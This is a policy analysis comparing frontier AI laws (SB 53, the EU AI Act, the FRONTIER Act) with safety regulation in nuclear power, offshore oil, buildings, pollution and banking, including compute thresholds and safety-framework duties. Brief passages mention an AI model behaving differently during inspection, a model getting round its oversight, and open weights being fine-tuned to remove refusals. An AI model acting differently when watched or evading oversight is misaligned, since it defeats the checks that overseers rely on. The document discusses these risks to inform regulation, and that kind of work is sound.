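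The new framework has already changed. On 1 July the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures that, according to POWER Magazine, would amend Part 53 as well as the older parts. Patel's *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (2026) reports that on 22 October, less than seven months after issuing Part 53, the NRC finalised another rule amending it. That rule lets applicants rely on earlier government authorisations and tests of demonstration reactors. The pace is partly due to politics. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that a presidential order had directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

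It is too early to know whether Part 53 works. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, but these are forecasts and cover only speed and cost. In November the NRC approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026), the NRC kept to an 18-month schedule even though the design had several features it had never approved before, such as refuelling while the reactor runs. That review must have begun about a year before Part 53 took effect, so it is better evidence of how well the NRC's staff work than of how well the new rule works. The company also needs a separate licence before it can load fuel, so the NRC will review the plant again once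 it is built.

At least one of the NRC's proposed changes moves away from general duties. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) describes a proposal to delete the principle that radiation exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable" while keeping the numerical limits. Whatever its merits, the proposal is workable because a dosimeter can measure a worker's exposure. Training compute is also easy to measure, but it is an input to a model and only loosely indicates how much harm the model could do.

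### Offshore oil: the British safety case

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift, apparently unaware, started the pump, and gas escaped and ignited. In 1990 Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that Britain replace its detailed offshore rules with a regime modelled on the one Norway adopted after a disaster in 1980. The government gave the job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

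The core of the British regime is a safety case for each installation. The operator writes it, and HSE must accept it. The National Academies describe how the process works:

1. The operator describes the installation, its surroundings, what it does and who is responsible for safety.
2. It identifies everything that could lead to a major accident and assesses how likely and how serious each possibility is.
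3. It explains its precautions and argues that they bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", the usual test in British safety law. It must consult workers' safety representatives along the way.
4. HSE's specialists examine the argument, ask for more detail or justification, and accept the case once it satisfies them.
5. The operator must then do what it promised. Failing to do so is a breach of the law, even if nobody gets hurt.
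6. The operator reviews the case at least every five years and after significant events, and submits proposed changes to HSE.

Most safety cases are several hundred pages long. The company has the burden of proof, whereas under an ordinary management-based rule an official has to show that the company's plan is inadequate.

Britain kept detailed guidance alongside its broad rules. One regulation requires only a means of safe evacuation, but HSE's code of practice adds that lifeboats should normally have places for 150% of the people on board. An operator can comply by following the code, or it can try to justify an approach it thinks is better. Many operators also support their safety cases by promising to follow detailed industry standards.

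The American regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), had a similar number of people doing a very different job. The figures, from the National Academies, date from the mid-2010s.

| | Britain (HSE) | United States (BSEE) |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore installations | About 320 | More than 2,000 |
| Staff | About 125 in the offshore division | About 120 inspectors |
| Inspections in a year | 135 planned, by teams of specialists who may stay two or three days | More than 20,000, often several sites in a day with a checklist |
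| Enforcement in a year | 35 notices, after finding more than 750 problems | 2,400 notices |

The low number of British notices doesn't by itself show whether HSE solves problems by discussion, as its officials told the committee, or is too lenient.

The United States has also tried management-based rules offshore, with less success at first. Its regulator proposed such a rule in 2006 but finalised it only in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil. The rule required every operator to have a safety management system and let operators audit themselves. Many adopted standardised programmes that did not fit their own operations, and they cared more about the documents than about using them. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement then required outside audits. Since it couldn't accredit the auditors itself,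 it gave that task to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. Many of the bureau's own inspectors knew how to work through a checklist but had never had to judge whether a company had found all its serious hazards.

There is little evidence that the North Sea approach prevents disasters. Norway's regulator combines data on events such as gas leaks and fires into an index, which suggests that the risk of a major accident fell by about half in a decade. The committee could not verify the estimate or attribute the fall to the regulations. British and Norwegian officials, companies and unions all told it that risk had fallen, but they run the system themselves. Outsiders can't easily check, because HSE does not publish the safety cases it accepts. One speaker from a North Sea coastal community thought the companies had too much freedom to decide which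 risks mattered.

The British and American regimes both require management systems, so the comparison suggests that much depends on whether the regulator can judge a plan and refuse it. Frontier AI only partly meets this condition. The main obstacle is hiring people who can tell a good argument about a model from a bad one. The number of reviews is a smaller problem, since HSE reviews about 100 safety cases a year, far more than the 24 model releases assumed in the earlier example, and bills operators for the staff time.

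Regulators also lack legal power, since none of the three state laws requires official approval before release. The safety frameworks these laws call for are therefore closer to the American offshore programmes than to British safety cases, and could realistically lead to similar paperwork.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s. For example, it required buildings to resist outside moisture adequately but let builders decide how. Many chose smooth cladding fixed directly to the frame, under roofs with little or no overhang. Water got behind the cladding and could not drain or dry out, so the timber frames rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the failure affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

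The National Academies cite this case as an example of standards so vague that regulators struggled to ensure performance. An inspector looking at a new wall cannot easily tell whether it resists moisture well enough. Its performance can often be measured only years later, after the builder has been paid, and the owner then has to pay for repairs. Private certifiers made the problem worse because they competed for business from the builders whose work they approved.

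A detailed standard contributed to the problem along with the vague duty. A timber standard revised in the 1990s allowed untreated wood in wall frames, where it rotted much faster than treated wood once wet. Builders who used it were following the standard, so replacing the vague duty with a precise one would have helped only if the precise one was right.

Catastrophic risk from frontier AI is harder to measure than the watertightness of a New Zealand building, which an inspector can test by spraying a wall with water. A duty to keep that risk "acceptable", with no agreed way to check it before release, would repeat the weakness of New Zealand's building code. Developers have one advantage over builders, which is that they can repair or withdraw a model after release if it runs on their own servers. They lose that advantage if they publish the weights or someone steals them.

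### Pollution plans in fourteen American states

During the 1990s, 14 US states required factories that handled toxic chemicals to review their production processes and draw up goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not require a particular technology or a specific cut in emissions. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time to see whether those under a planning law changed more than those in states without one.

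Releases of toxic chemicals fell more at the plants with a planning duty, and these plants were more likely to cut pollution at its source. According to the National Academies, the researcher estimated the difference at about 30% after controlling for other factors. So if a plant without the duty released 100 tonnes, a comparable plant with it would release about 70. The National Academies committee knew of no other study that could support a causal link between management-based rules and better results.

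After six years, factories in the states with planning laws no longer showed a statistically significant improvement. A plausible explanation is that factories found the easiest savings, such as wasted solvent, when they wrote their first plans and had less to find later. Other conditions may also have changed. Either way, a legislature that copies this approach should expect to revise it.

Bennear's data are also hard to interpret because they come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their own releases. She therefore also examined whether plants with a planning duty reported fewer chemicals, since a change in reporting could be mistaken for a change in emissions. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on pollution planning, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how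 well regulators can verify them. If a regulator starts catching false reports, reported pollution may rise even as the rules begin to work.

Other results are suggestive at best. Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) report that insurance claims for damage fell by 40% in roughly the ten years after the federal government introduced management-based rules for major chemical plants. They had no comparison group like Bennear's, and they warn against concluding that the rules caused the drop.

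The chemical industry also has a voluntary version, a trade association programme called Responsible Care. It requires managers to assess accident risks and write emergency plans but sets no required level of performance (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were reducing pollution no faster than other chemical companies. This is a reason to doubt that developers' safety frameworks would have achieved much if they had stayed voluntary.

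Planning worked for a time because chemical releases were measurable and because some of the problems the plans uncovered were probably worth fixing anyway, since wasted chemicals cost money. A developer may likewise find cheap improvements when it first writes a safety framework, such as closing an account through which outsiders could reach its model weights. But delaying a profitable model for three months of testing would cost the developer money, and frontier AI has no counterpart to the federal register of chemical releases. The best evidence for management-based rules concerns routine pollution, which resembles a catastrophe less than the other harms in these cases do.

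### Principles without scrutiny: British banks before 2008

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks under eleven broad principles and a long rulebook. One principle required a firm to take reasonable care to control its affairs and manage its risks. In the years before the financial crisis, the FSA promoted the principle-based approach as a strength and moved further towards it.

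Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, financed long-term home loans by borrowing heavily in short-term markets, which froze in August 2007. A month later its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. In 2008 the FSA's internal audit found that supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough about the weakness of its business model.

The Turner Review, which the FSA's chairman Adair Turner published in March 2009, put much of the blame on the assumptions behind supervision. Officials had believed that markets would largely correct themselves and that a bank's senior managers were better placed than a regulator to judge its risks. So they checked whether banks had proper systems and procedures, but seldom challenged the business itself. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that month that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". Turner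 called for more intensive supervision by more specialised staff.

The 2008 financial crisis did not prove that detailed rules would have worked better. The Turner Review found that international capital rules had required banks to hold far too little of their own money against trading losses. Those rules were highly technical and relied on the banks' own mathematical models, which were fitted to recent and unusually calm markets. Banks also failed in the United States, which had a more rule-bound tradition of supervision.

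In banking, incentives decided the outcome. Managers earned large rewards while their risks paid off, and taxpayers bore much of the loss when they did not. Frontier developers face similarly lopsided incentives. Their managers may fear an AI disaster more than bankers feared a crash, but that fear is a weak safeguard when they are racing competitors. Banking also shows a danger in assuming, as Schuett and colleagues do, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. The FSA started with a similar belief about bankers and gradually came to trust their judgement of what was safe.

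### What generalises

The National Academies advise matching the rule to the problem, the companies and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and don't recommend any one kind. Management-based rules suit risks that differ from site to site and arise from interactions that officials can't foresee. They also need companies that can analyse their own risks and a regulator that can check the work. The National Academies warn that such rules may be less effective than hoped where either is missing and can't be created.

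Frontier AI has poorly understood risks and capable companies, but it mainly lacks an expert regulator. Legislators who choose management-based duties for frontier AI will therefore need to pay for expert staff at the regulator.

All four countries the committee studied (the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway) combine detailed rules for known hazards with management duties for the rest, but they disagree about how detailed those duties should be. The US pipeline regulator began with flexible duties and has made them more prescriptive because operators found them ambiguous and some performed poorly. Britain and Norway have deliberately avoided adding as much detail, out of concern that too much direction would lead companies to stop taking responsibility. Regulation in older industries has therefore not always become more specific, though it is reasonable to expect that rules for frontier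 AI will as knowledge grows.

Large pipeline operators prefer flexibility, but small ones told the committee that they often prefer detailed rules, even "one-size-fits-all" ones, because they lack the staff to do their own risk analysis. Their preference supports the case for short, plain rules for small AI developers, perhaps as an optional checklist alongside the general duty.

### Accident records and stable technology

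One objection is that none of this carries over to frontier AI. Nuclear engineers and oil companies had decades of accident records and machines that changed slowly. A valve fails today for much the same reasons as it did ten years ago, and it doesn't behave differently during an inspection, as an AI model might. If a safety case were reviewed only every five years, several generations of frontier models would be released between reviews.

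The objection applies most strongly to methods that depend on such records. A probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor combines failure rates for thousands of parts, and an equally precise risk estimate for a frontier model would be mostly guesswork. A safety case for a model will also be weaker evidence than one for an oil platform. HSE's specialists can compare an operator's argument with established engineering standards, but an AI regulator would often have to judge whether a new test measures anything useful.

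That objection is weaker against the lessons about institutions. The older regulators also lacked good records of the catastrophes they most feared, because such events were so rare, and offshore drilling was moving into deeper water and higher pressures before Deepwater Horizon. Regulators used near misses as evidence instead. Norway tracks gas leaks and losses of well control, and BSEE set up a confidential system for reporting close calls. The committee cautions that such data may not track disasters closely enough to serve as legal limits, but regulators can use them to see where risks are growing. AI agencies could do the same if developers also reported the failures that a safeguard caught in time.

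Slow rule-making is also riskier for AI than it was for nuclear power, because AI changes quickly and developers can usually release new models before the rules are ready. While the NRC was writing Part 53, nobody could build a commercial reactor without its permission.

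## Deciding which developers are covered

Frontier AI developers don't have to apply for a licence, which is how a nuclear regulator knows which companies it supervises. The law therefore has to describe frontier developers clearly enough for a company to tell whether it is covered. Legislators use three kinds of test: the computing power used to develop a model, the money a company earns or spends, and a regulator's decision to designate a particular model.

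California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions in SB 53, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act's text. The department has to consider whether a company could know before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether an outsider could verify the answer.

Training compute gives regulators early warning, because a developer plans and pays for its computing power before a large training run begins. But the figure can be hard to verify, since developers rarely publish it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but the most suitable measure at present.

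Revenue is easier to verify, at least for a listed company, but it is an even weaker sign of danger. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors could train one of the world's most capable models without any revenue. A spending test would cover that laboratory, though someone would have to decide which expenses count as AI development.

Designation can be the most accurate test because officials look at the model itself. But it gives developers the least warning, and it works only if the regulator notices the model.

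### The thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act uses both a compute threshold and designation by the European Commission to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" and so carry heavier duties. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters, the training data and the compute.

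The American state laws combine compute with revenue. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not include that exemption.

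The FRONTIER Act bill adds a spending test. Its two upper tiers depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, again including affiliates, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Law or bill | Compute | Company size | Designation of a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations for presumed systemic risk | None | Yes |
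| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 | Large: revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | More than 10^26 | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | No |

Exceeding the EU threshold creates a presumption that a model is covered, which a developer can contest by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue while officials consider the argument. The developer can't rely on its safeguards to make this case, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still belongs to the class of models that need them.

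A second, lower threshold helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, and so whether the EU's basic duties apply. The guidelines set it at 10^23 training operations for models that generate text, speech, images or video. The threshold is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 operations just to transcribe speech is still not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing well.

Under the American laws, a company's size matters only if it has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A business with $50 billion in revenue that has never done so is not a frontier developer. A start-up that trains such a model is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it is exempt from the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

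The state and federal size tests can classify the same developer differently. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $450 million that spends $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but is not large in California. A competitor with annual revenue of $600 million that spends $900 million on AI over three years is large in California but would not be under the bill. The imaginary laboratory with $3 billion and no sales is large under neither test, because the bill requires some revenue as well as spending.

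Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* finds that the state's two numerical thresholds keep the law's scope clear and narrow for now, but that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

### Counting the operations

A developer usually estimates the compute for a training run with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count.

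Take a model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of the American one. A developer planning such a run must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25, which can be before training starts. In the notification, the developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

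Suppose the developer then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If this takes another 8 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.16 × 10^26, just above the American threshold. All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act count this later training. California and New York also count computing power that a developer "intends to use", so under those two states' laws, a company that planned the reinforcement learning from the start was a frontier developer from its first day of training.

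In this example, reinforcement learning accounts for 69% of the total. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that observers in mid-2025 estimated that all training after the first phase made up only 10% to 20% of the total, though many expected that share to grow. At those shares, the same model would have used between 4.0 and 4.5 × 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold. Whether a law counts later training mattered little when most training happened in one long run, but it can now determine whether the law applies.

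### Companies that modify another developer's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained. In New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on another developer's model is not a frontier developer. It is harder to decide whether a company is covered when it trains the model further.

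The Commission's guidelines use a relative test. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model above, before its reinforcement learning, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. The test is relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed threshold would treat large and small models differently.

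The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. Some dangerous ones use far less. For example, when a model's weights are public, a user can train away many of its refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat a small but dangerous modification as creating a new model, but the company responsible would have had little warning.

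Read literally, the American definitions can cover a model but none of the companies that made it. Suppose one company trains the base model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and a second, unrelated company adds the 8 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. In the EU, the second company is clearly a provider. In California, the finished model is covered because it took more than 10^26 operations to train, but the act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and neither company has.

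A court could avoid this result by adding the original training run to the second company's total, since the act counts that run towards the model's compute. But under the same reading, anyone who lightly retrains a public model already above the threshold might count as a frontier developer. New York's definition has the same wording. An Illinois Senate amendment expressly addressed people who modify a frontier model, but the final definitions contain no such clause. Adding a sentence to each act would settle the question, and the EU's one-third test is a reasonable model for it.

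### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which developers are covered mainly by the company's size. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball has since worked at the White House and moved to OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

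They accept that laws often rely on proxies, but think training compute is becoming a bad one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better the longer it reasons. This extra computing happens after training, so it doesn't count toward any threshold. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 operations.

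Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that lawmakers can define training compute precisely for long. Developers train models on text generated by other models, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate it. They would also have to decide whether to count work that is repeated when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. A model might one day keep learning after release, so that every use adds to its total. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

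Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products change constantly and can become riskier overnight if the bank's own controls fail. Regulating products one at a time makes more sense for drugs, which do not change after they leave the factory.

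They also reject a test based directly on dangerous abilities, though it sounds more accurate, because a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for those abilities. Governments currently depend on developers to look for them.

A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that the few firms at the frontier could hardly hide such a split. The American laws guard against it by counting a developer and its affiliates together.

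Counting a developer's costs can be as open to dispute as counting its compute. The sample law counts research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could argue over for years. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation, so in principle a company near the limit could stay under it by spending less on safety.

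A more serious problem is that a small company may build something dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, raises a similar concern. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the experts warned that tests based on a company's properties "may inadvertently ignore key players" and suggested that training compute might be the most attractive option. Their example was the number of employees, which is a much worse guide to AI capability than research spending. But the warning applies to spending too if powerful models become cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

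Ball and Ramakrishnan are more persuasive about what the law should cover once it applies to a company. California's safety framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models, so a large developer could leave out a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. A law could still use compute to determine which companies are covered, then apply its duties to everything risky that those companies do. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this hybrid a sensible intermediate step. It would close the gap without requiring a definition of AI research spending.

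### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As chips improve and budgets grow, more companies pass it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Training methods also improve, so developers can reach the same abilities with fewer operations, and capable models fall below the threshold.

The second effect was already visible in early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini models passed 10^26. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 performed about as well as o1 on mathematics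 and coding tests.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold every year, while the compute needed for any given ability halves every year. An ability that first appears in a run of 10^26 operations, the largest at the time, would need only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, when the largest run would use 6.4 × 10^27. A regulator would then have to lower the threshold to an eighth of its original value to keep covering every model with that ability, or multiply it by 64 to cover only models as close to the frontier as before.

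Legislators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. The EU aims to cover the frontier, and says in its guidelines that it expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to rise as models improve. California also aims at the frontier, but its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. A threshold that follows the frontier makes sense if the main danger is new and unfamiliar abilities. It makes less sense for help with biological weapons, which is just as dangerous when a cheap model can provide it.

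The compute thresholds have barely changed. SB 1047's supporters chose 10^26 operations in 2024 to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The FRONTIER Act used the same figure in July 2026, and the consolidated text of the EU AI Act still had 10^25 that month.

### Keeping the thresholds current

| Law or bill | Who can change the main thresholds | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | When necessary to reflect the state of the art |
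| California | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Advice due by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
| New York | The legislature; the oversight office may recommend changes | Up or down | Yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois | The legislature; the state agency may recommend changes | Up or down | Yearly reports from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years; 180 days' notice |

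New York's office can also make rules to implement its act, but the act doesn't expressly let it change the thresholds. The three states' thresholds are therefore the most stable for companies but the slowest to correct. California's first set of advice is due within weeks, and in November 2026 Singer and colleagues still listed which companies to cover among the state's open design questions.

The FRONTIER Act allows faster changes, but the Under Secretary may only raise the compute threshold. The July text of the bill, which Trahan's office published, also requires the Under Secretary to aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in training efficiency. Those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, which the Under Secretary cannot do. The restriction protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand its reach.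 But if a model trained with less compute than the threshold turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the act to cover its developer.

A threshold set in dollars allows more computing as prices fall. New York's original act applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing power, but the final version dropped this condition to match California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as many operations before reaching $100 million, without any amendment to the law. This keeps out companies far behind the frontier, but it also lets more cheap, capable models escape coverage. A limit set as a share of the world's largest training run would follow the frontier more closely, but developers could not apply it without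 confidential information about their competitors' training runs.

Regulators can change a threshold most quickly through guidance, provided the threshold is not in the statute. In spring 2025, the Commission's working paper proposed 10^22 operations as the threshold for a general-purpose model. The final guidelines, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares with the working paper, raised it to 10^23 a few months later, in July. The Commission raised it because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the act should cover. But guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, so a company that relies on this threshold has less certainty than one that relies on the act.

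Of these arrangements, the EU's is the best suited to a technology in which training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to danger. Its fixed threshold lets most developers work out whether they will be covered before they train a model, and the Commission can raise or lower the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. The American laws could add a similar power to designate models without losing much certainty if it were narrow, with published criteria and a right for the developer to contest the decision. Developers would still have to trust the regulator to use the power sparingly, and the regulator would need enough technical staff to identify a dangerous small model before it caused harm.

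## Requiring developers to write and follow their own safety framework

California's main requirement for large frontier developers is that they write, publish and follow a safety framework. The legislature chose the topics the framework must cover, and the company decides what to promise about each one. A company that breaks one of its promises violates state law. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same approach.

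Before SB 53, AI companies had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counts twelve companies that kept this promise and six that did not. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that publishing a framework had become industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It therefore required the largest developers to publish one.

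### What California requires

In the copy of SB 53 on AGORA, a database of AI laws, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. setting thresholds to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
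5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round its oversight

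A developer can address the second and third topics together. For example, it might write that if a model helps novices past a certain point in a test on biological weapons, the company will not release the model until outside experts have spent two weeks trying and failing to get past its safeguards. The tenth topic covers harm that could happen before any customer has the model. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of this risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

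Every frontier developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model, stating basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put this in the model card it would probably publish anyway. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public, provided it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The report can come out on the same day as the model, so outsiders have no right to read it before the release.

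The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act doesn't define a good justification, and no official has to approve the one given. The act also doesn't specify which version the developer must follow between making the change and publishing it.

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption doesn't cover conduct, so a developer that skips a promised test by honest mistake still breaks the law.

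### Employees who report a breach

Outsiders can rarely see whether a developer has kept its promises, so SB 53 protects some of the employees who can. A "covered employee" may report that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. If the company then dismisses the employee, and the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

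The California AI law's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who works on training speed and notices that a promised test never took place probably isn't covered.

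That engineer still has some protection. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees who report violations, and breaking a published framework is now a violation. But if the engineer sees a serious danger that breaks no promise in the framework and no other law, they may not be protected under either law. A vague framework therefore makes it riskier for most of a developer's staff to speak up.

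### Where New York and Illinois differ

The New York and Illinois laws are close to California's, though New York's oversight office can make rules to implement its act. KPMG (2026) notes that Illinois goes the furthest of the three, and its main addition is a yearly independent audit.

All three states can let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state one. Only Illinois extends this option to the safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If a federal agency set suitable requirements for what safety frameworks contain, Illinois could accept them without a new statute, while California would have to amend SB 53.

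### Why the duty is clear and adaptable

A developer's lawyers can check a planned release against the safety framework its own staff wrote under SB 53, whereas a duty to take reasonable care makes the developer guess what a court will expect. The legislature also did not need to know which tests work to write the law.

The duty is adaptable because developers can rewrite their own frameworks. A company that finds a better test in March can start using it that month and explain the change by April. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about seven years to write Part 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as flexible, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, since prescriptive rules can't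 keep pace with AI.

Both advantages depend on what the company chooses to write. Suppose two developers release similar models. The first promised that outside experts would attack its safeguards for three weeks but stopped them after two. The second promised to "consider outside testing where appropriate" and did none. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the first model is better tested. Precise promises give the Attorney General more grounds to sue, so a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to be vague.

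The statute does little to counter that advice. Analysts for the California Assembly wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings reads it more strictly, as requiring frameworks to "include independent assessments". The Assembly analysts' reading seems closer to the text, which only requires a developer to describe how it *approaches* using outside parties. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that companies must say what they are doing but don't have to prove that it works.

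A framework can't be empty, though. The act defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Attorney General could argue that a page of general intentions contains no protocols. It is hard to say how much detail would satisfy a court.

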